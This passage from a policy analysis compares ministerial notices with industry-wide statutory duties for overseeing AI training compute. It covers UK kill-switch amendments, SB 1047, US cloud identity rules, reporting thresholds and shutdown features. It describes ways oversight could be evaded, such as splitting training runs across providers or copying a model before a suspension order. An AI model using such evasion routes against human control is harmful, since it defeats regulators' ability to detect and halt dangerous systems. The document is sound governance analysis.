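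It is less clear how far the bill covers AI companies themselves. According to amendments published by the UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service to find out whether the definition already included generative AI.

In October 2026 the government proposed its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, warning that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The developer of an AI model used by a data centre could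 come within the law as a critical supplier.

Smith's main complaint is that such a broad power was introduced at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little time for scrutiny. That objection is fair whatever the merits of the power. But even on her reading, the amendment would let the government examine a developer because a data centre depends on its model, whereas compute oversight uses the data centre to find out what the developer is doing.

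### A proposal for a shutdown switch

The closest British proposal to a compute notice was *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), which proposed "last-resort powers" for the government to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward, and eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives.

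Sobel's amendment deals with the capability as well as the order to use it. Regulations would have to make operators of data centres used for AI:

- have the technical infrastructure needed to comply with a shutdown order
- provide a secure channel through which the minister could contact them
- hold regular emergency exercises
- follow set procedures, including incident reports, before restarting.

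An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit a crime. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in each House. The regulations could also let officials themselves close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules. In that case the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

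The amendment would have put a general duty on operators, with individual orders issued only when the power was used. This is closer to CALEA than to a capability notice. A minister would not have had to choose which data centres should have a switch before knowing where an emergency would occur.

But the amendment's definition of an emergency is surprisingly narrow. A computer network that the bill protects must already have been compromised, and an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre must have caused or contributed to the compromise. The amendment defines "used or deployed" as being available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model that was still in training, or that a developer used only internally, would not seem to count, however dangerous it was. The minister also could not shut down a risky training run before it did any damage.

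The Commons debated Sobel's amendment along with many others on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but MPs never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, and Sobel's is not among them.

The idea came up again in September. Howse (2026) reported on the 4th, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Peers were also calling for an emergency "AI kill switch", according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

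The government rejected the switch within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong argument against trying to block a model that runs on American servers, but it is weaker for an AI system that is causing harm from a data centre in Britain, where cutting the power would at least stop that copy.

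The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was not persuaded that existing powers are enough. In November it listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and inadequate controls on training. It also noted that the UK has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. These findings suggest that capability notices cannot fill the gaps.

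No Australian minister or MP appears to have made a similar proposal in 2025 or 2026.

### What a new statute would need

A government that wanted to use notices for AI oversight would first have to create a legal power for them to support. Adding compute providers to the companies that can receive notices would achieve little, since most are probably covered already. For a shutdown switch, the new power could be an order that a judge could make on evidence that a particular computing job was likely to cause serious harm. A notice could then require a provider to be able to carry out such an order within, for example, an hour.

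Reports of training runs need a different legal basis because no later order would trigger them. The statute itself would have to authorise the reports, and specify how large a run must be before it is reported and what the report must contain. "AI safety" would be far too vague a purpose, because it could justify handing over a customer's code, training data and test results when the government might only need to know who was training a model and how much computing power they were using.

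The statute would also need a public list of what a notice can require. Britain's 2018 list is a starting point, but some of its obligations are too general. A useful list for compute would, for instance, allow a notice to require a provider to measure how many chips a job uses, but not to inspect the job's contents. Sobel's amendment left most of this to later regulations.

An agency also needs legal authority to use the capability. Existing laws give that authority mostly to the police and intelligence agencies, which have little reason to monitor lawful training runs. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. Parliament would have to give the Institute legal powers or choose another body.

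The rule would also need to cover how reports are shared. A report that a company has just begun its largest training run would be valuable to its competitors and to foreign spies. Customers would reasonably want to know whether the police, the tax authorities or allied governments could see it. If the statute left this open, agencies could gradually turn a system for spotting dangerous training runs into a general record of who uses AI chips and when.

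## Targeted orders and industry-wide duties compared for compute oversight

A new statute on AI oversight would have to settle which compute providers must prepare to report training runs and carry out shutdown orders. Most proposals would bind every provider of a certain kind or size. None of the main proposals would have ministers give notices to individual providers.

### Proposals so far

Heim and colleagues, who proposed their oversight features in 2024, rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible because providers already do it. Providers cannot yet stop only the jobs that involve a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues point out that the US government would need new legal powers to make providers halt training runs that break safety rules. Their scheme is still a research proposal, offered as a starting point for debate.

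The US Commerce Department proposed a binding rule in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have to tell the department about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyber attacks. American customers would not face these checks.

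The department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. Two months earlier, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on which the training reports were based. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021.

California came closer to passing a law. Both houses approved the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. It covered anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. When a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to:

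- identify the customer and its source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The section on clusters would have required operators to maintain a shutdown capability, but it named nobody who could order its use, though the Attorney General could have sought an injunction against a company that broke the Act. An operator that ignored its duties would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation. That is small compared with the cost of the training runs, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from one of those.

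The law California did pass a year later, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), puts duties on large developers but leaves out the duties on cluster operators.

The bill that has gone furthest in Congress concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can generally rent the same chips in a third country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate such remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, announced a Senate version the month before. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still awaiting a vote on 30 July 2026 and might pass as part of the annual defence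 bill.

The Remote Access Security Act would leave the department to decide which chips, countries and customers to restrict. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Even with a broader definition, the bill would mainly keep certain customers out and would not by itself make providers report training runs.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Other bills in Congress would put mandatory duties on AI developers. One from the same week would require them to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Eleven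 AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

A bill from November 2026 would require data centres that are used for AI and draw more than 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

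Nearly all the mandatory proposals would impose industry-wide duties. Only the Commerce Department's rule includes something like a targeted order, and that order targets foreign customers and countries.

### One oversight duty under both models

A statute could require a report of every training run above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in both SB 1047 and the 2023 executive order. It could also let a judge order a provider to suspend a dangerous job.

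Consider a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At full speed, the chips would reach the threshold in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. A real training run might average 40 per cent of full speed and take about 145 days. The provider can therefore tell from its billing records that a customer who rented all the chips for six weeks did not cross the threshold there. Heim and colleagues call this upper limit on a customer's computation a theoretical compute budget.

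A customer who rents the chips for six months could have done one huge training run, several smaller ones, or no training at all. The provider can ask the customer to declare the purpose and then check the answer against data on power use and traffic between machines. In published tests, software using data from the machines distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But the tests mostly used standardised jobs, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

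Under an industry-wide duty, the regulator publishes the threshold, the reporting form and a start date. Every provider with a large enough cluster must comply from that date and can choose its own way of measuring. A customer can read the rule before renting any chips.

Under the notice model, only the providers a minister picks have to report, and each notice goes through its own consultation and approval. One company might have to install new measuring software within three months, while another might only have to send the billing data it already has.

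The two models differ less when a judge orders a suspension. The order can bind a provider whether or not it has received a notice, and providers already know how to cut off customers who break their terms of service. An unprepared provider may need a day instead of an hour, because its staff must check that the order is genuine and find the right machines. That delay could be serious if an AI system is attacking a power grid, but the government can still have the job stopped. The government has no similar fallback for a training run that nobody reports, so gaps in coverage harm reporting more than suspension.

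### How much each model would cover

Suppose providers with notices hold a share S of a country's AI computing capacity, and the customers to be overseen are spread across all providers in proportion to capacity. If a fraction m of those customers at providers with notices move to providers without them, the notices still cover S(1 − m) of the customers to be overseen. For example, with illustrative values of 75 per cent for S and 20 per cent for m, coverage is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent.

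A general duty that exempts the smallest 5 per cent of capacity starts with 95 per cent coverage. If 20 per cent of the customers leave under this duty too, coverage falls to 76 per cent, which is slightly more than the notices would cover if no customers moved.

Fewer customers would probably leave under a general duty, because their only alternatives would be capacity abroad or the exempt 5 per cent. The exempt providers are a poor option for a large training run, since a company with 500 of the chips described above would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ calculations at 40 per cent of full speed. If only 5 per cent of the customers left, the general duty would cover about 90 per cent.

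The result for notices depends heavily on the number of providers. In a concentrated market, three companies might each have 25 per cent of capacity, a fourth 20 per cent, and small firms the rest. In a fragmented market, 100 companies might have 1 per cent each.

| Arrangement | Capacity covered | Customers who leave | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated market, notices to the three largest | 75% | 20% | 60% |
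| Concentrated market, notices to the four largest | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Concentrated market, general duty with the 5% exemption | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Fragmented market, notices to three companies | 3% | 20% | 2.4% |

In the concentrated market, the fourth notice covers another 20 per cent of capacity and the only large domestic provider that customers could have moved to in order to evade oversight. With 100 equal companies, the government would need 95 notices to cover the same capacity. If each lasted two years, as in Britain, officials would have to renew 47 or 48 a year on average and consult the company each time.

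The market for large-scale AI computing looks concentrated. Heim and colleagues note that it has consolidated because large data centres are cheaper to run per chip, and that few providers could host the biggest training runs. A few notices could therefore cover most of a country's capacity, if ministers recognise when a new company has become large enough to warrant one.

A general duty can also leave gaps if its size threshold is too high. A data centre would need 100,000 of the chips in this example to meet SB 1047's definition of a cluster. The data centre with 20,000 would have fallen outside it, although it could train a model above the bill's limit in about five months. It would probably also fall outside the proposed environmental duty, since it would draw only 28 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The threshold would have to be about 8,000 chips to cover every data centre that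 could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations within a year.

Customers might also split a training run among several providers so that no single part is large enough to report. Heim and colleagues expect this to be difficult when the threshold is just above the size of existing models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare chips and coordinate the work among them. Notices make evasion easier if they leave out even one provider large enough to host the whole run.

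A customer can split its work between providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Providers can make this harder by reporting how fast each customer uses computing as well as the total. A customer that rents enough chips to reach the threshold in four months would then appear in the reports even if it left after one. Someone has to combine the reports from different providers, which is much easier when they all use the same form.

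### Speed and changing technology

Once the statute is in place, notices are clearly faster than industry-wide duties. Consultation can take as little as a few weeks, and providers already keep billing records, so a government could probably receive its first reports within a few months.

The American identity rule shows how long a general duty can take to introduce. In January 2021, the President ordered the Commerce Department to propose the rule. The department asked for comments that September, received 21, and published a draft in January 2024. Four years after the order, the department still had not issued a final rule. Some of the delay may reflect changes of government and priorities, which would have affected notices too.

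Agencies can also be slow to remove a general rule, whereas a notice with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which proposed a three-tier system of export licences for advanced chips, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The department later decided to rescind parts of it. It sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

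A further argument for individual orders is that compute providers run their systems in different ways. Some manage the software on their machines and can measure what each chip is doing. Others rent out "bare metal", where the customer controls all the software and the provider controls only the building and the network. Heim and colleagues also expect the signs of a large training run to change as developers adopt new chips and methods. A notice can specify what each company must measure and can be revised when that company's system changes.

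A general duty can handle much of this by specifying the required result. For example, it could require providers to estimate total computing to within 20 per cent and let them choose the method. The legislature can also let an agency adjust the numbers. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its thresholds every year from 2027. The agency would still have had trouble if total computing became a poor guide to danger, for example because a new technique produced very capable models from small training runs. Notices that relied on the same measure would also have missed those models.

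### Small providers and competition

The burden on small providers depends more on what a duty requires than on whether it applies to the whole industry. The Commerce Department's rule would apply to any American company that rents out computing infrastructure, including web hosts with no AI chips. The department estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to design an identity-checking programme. Each annual update would take half a week to two weeks, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time, and staff would have to check every new foreign customer.

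This work would be a trivial burden for Amazon but a noticeable one for a host with five employees. The proposal would let a company copy another provider's programme or apply for an exemption if it had good security practices. A duty that applied only to companies with at least 8,000 AI chips would not cover the small host at all. Any company with that many chips has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment and can handle a few weeks of paperwork.

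Medium-sized providers have more reason to worry. Heim and colleagues warn that new requirements could raise the cost of entering the market and give the largest companies even more power. They suggest that public bodies set standards and support free software for the required measurements. Companies that do not receive a notice avoid the added costs, but those that do may lose customers to rivals with no reporting duty.

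Ministers could also misuse their power to choose which companies receive notices. They might spare a domestic company they hope will become a national champion, or burden one whose owner has criticised them. Judicial review offers some protection, but a judge who examines one notice at a time may not see that a similar company never received one. Under a general duty, a company just above the threshold can check that its competitors have the same obligations.

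### Security

An intruder who could send a false order to a shutdown feature might stop an AI service that a hospital relies on. An industry-wide duty would give hackers more of these features to target than notices would, as CALEA did with wiretap systems.

Providers can already cut off their customers, so the added risk of a shutdown feature depends on how the government designs it. Letting officials stop machines remotely would create a new mechanism for attackers to exploit in every data centre covered by the duty. An attacker who broke into the system could do much less if it only let officials send a message, which an employee had to confirm by telephone before acting. The call might add ten minutes to an emergency shutdown, which seems an acceptable delay.

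The reports would also attract foreign spies, and Heim and colleagues consider good providers' ordinary security almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. The government's own database might be the most attractive target because it would hold reports from all these companies. A general duty would put more reports there than a few notices would. Under either model, shorter reports would limit the damage from a breach.

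### Customers and data centres abroad

Neither approach can do much about a foreign provider that has no connection to the country. Companies that commented on the American identity rule warned that foreign customers might switch to providers based outside the United States. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by extending the duty to foreign resellers, because American companies supply so much of the world's cloud computing, an advantage that Britain and Australia lack.

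A smaller country therefore needs other governments to adopt similar rules, and they can copy a public duty more easily than a secret notice. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering. They also suggest that countries that control the supply of advanced chips could sell them only to places that oversee their use. This might work while the United States and its allies dominate chip production, but it could damage American chip companies and encourage their competitors.

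Reports about foreign customers can cause disputes even between allies. The EU's highest court, for example, has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

A notice could handle this kind of arrangement for one company, but a secret notice might surprise the foreign government, as Britain's notice to Apple surprised Washington. A published rule that treated British and American providers alike would give Washington less reason to feel singled out.

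### Whether safety rules need secrecy

Governments keep surveillance notices secret mainly so that suspects do not learn which services the police can tap. Most customers affected by compute oversight are companies doing lawful work, and the government wants them to know the rules. A developer has a strong reason to register a large training run and complete any required safety tests if it knows its provider will report the run, but it cannot respond to a reporting duty that is kept secret from it.

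The public also has more reason to feel safe if it knows that providers can stop a dangerous job. Secret notices would not provide that reassurance, and journalists and legislators could not find out whether the stop feature worked in tests.

The one good argument for keeping the recipients secret is that evasive customers cannot deliberately choose a provider without a notice if they do not know which providers have one. In the coverage example, secrecy might reduce the share of customers who leave from 20 to 5 per cent. Coverage by the three notices would then rise from 60 to 71 per cent, still well below the 90 per cent for a general duty with the same share leaving.

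Such secrecy would probably not last. A customer whose provider asks for proof of identity and a declaration about training will notice if a rival asks for neither. Large customers compare offers from several providers and have lawyers read the contracts. A notice that only required billing data would be easier to keep secret because customers would see no change, but it would not deter them for the same reason.

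Some details should stay confidential under any regulatory model. Heim and colleagues compare checks on suspicious customers to selective tax audits, where everyone knows the tax rules but not who will be audited. Similarly, the government could publish the reporting threshold but keep secret how providers detect disguised training runs.

A suspension order may need to stay secret for a few hours, because a customer who learned of it early could copy the model to another data centre before the provider acted. Once the job has stopped, there is usually little reason to hide the order from the customer, who needs to know about it to appeal. Keeping an order secret does not require hiding which companies must have the shutdown feature.

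### The best case for each model

Supporters of notices can argue that only a handful of companies matter, so officials should deal with each one directly. A team that knows four data centre networks well will understand their technical limits better than a legislature writing for a whole industry. The team can start with the provider that hosts the most training runs and correct its mistakes in the next notice. If developers change their methods, the team can vary four notices in a few months, while an industry-wide rule might take years to amend.

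However, a general duty with a high threshold would bind the same four companies, and officials could still consult each one and learn about its systems. It would also bind a fifth company automatically once that company became large enough, whereas with notices a minister would have to spot the company's growth and begin a new consultation. Concentration makes notices practical, but it also removes most of the usual objection that general duties burden companies that will never be useful. The argument from speed is better than the argument from concentration, at least until the industry-wide rule exists.

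A strong argument for a general duty is that it is public. The legislature debates it, companies and their customers can read it, and a court's interpretation of it applies to everyone. Because all providers have the same duty, none can attract customers by promising to report less than its rivals. The duty also stays in force when the minister changes, whereas a new minister could quietly let existing notices lapse.

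Critics can reply that evaders can use a public threshold to work out how large a run they can hide. Criminals already divide large cash payments into smaller ones to avoid triggering bank reports. Customers could split training runs in the same way, though moving computing work among providers is much harder than making several trips to a bank. A general duty may also become outdated, as CALEA did when people moved from telephone calls to messaging apps. An agency can update a threshold fairly easily, but it usually needs the legislature to extend the duty to a kind of company that the law leaves out.

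In-house computing is difficult to oversee through either targeted orders or industry-wide duties. Many leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close ties to the company that does, so a provider may have to report on itself or on a business partner. Provider and developer would both gain from hiding a run that might attract restrictions. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A general duty could authorise inspections everywhere, while an individual order could require independent measuring equipment at a company that officials had reason to distrust.

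### Combined designs

A government could combine the two models by publishing a list of oversight features and then ordering individual providers to build the ones it needs, much as Britain does for surveillance. For compute oversight, there is little reason to keep the orders secret, so the government could also publish the name of each company that receives one and the features it must build.

A government could instead put a general duty on every provider above a certain size and use individual orders only for unusual cases. Canada's Bill C-22 would mix regulations and orders in roughly this way. The US Commerce Department's proposal also combines a general duty with individual decisions. Every American provider would have to check foreign customers, but the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider with good security practices. After an investigation, the Secretary could also make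 providers refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers from a country where such use was common.

Exemptions are a useful addition to a general duty because they let a government tailor it without secret demands. A provider that rents chips only for film animation could ask to send one short report a year. The regulator would publish the exemption, and competitors could object or apply for the same treatment.

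The two combined designs would have different results in some common situations, assuming a size threshold of 8,000 chips:

| Situation | Public list with individual orders | General duty with orders for special cases |
|---|---|---|
| A new provider opens with 30,000 chips | It has no duty until the minister gives it an order | It must report from its first day |
| A provider with 3,000 chips hosts a risky project | The minister can order it to report | The minister can order it to report |
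| A developer trains models in its own large data centre | The order can include independent measurement | The general duty applies, and an order can add independent measurement |
| A large provider never hosts a big training run | It probably never receives an order | It must have a reporting system or get an exemption |
| Developers adopt a method that the reports miss | The minister varies each order | The regulator amends the rule and can use orders in the meantime |

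The public list is cheaper to start and may suit a government that does not yet know which features work. The government could order two providers to test a reporting system for a year before deciding whether to extend the duty to others. The main danger is that the test becomes permanent, since officials may be satisfied with two cooperative companies while the riskiest customers move to a third.

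A general duty with special orders closes that gap, but ministers might rely on the orders because issuing one is quicker than changing the duty. The legislature could prevent this by limiting what an order can add and how long it lasts. It could also require the regulator to consult on a general rule once, for example, three companies have received the same order. If the regulator decided against the rule, the three orders would expire.
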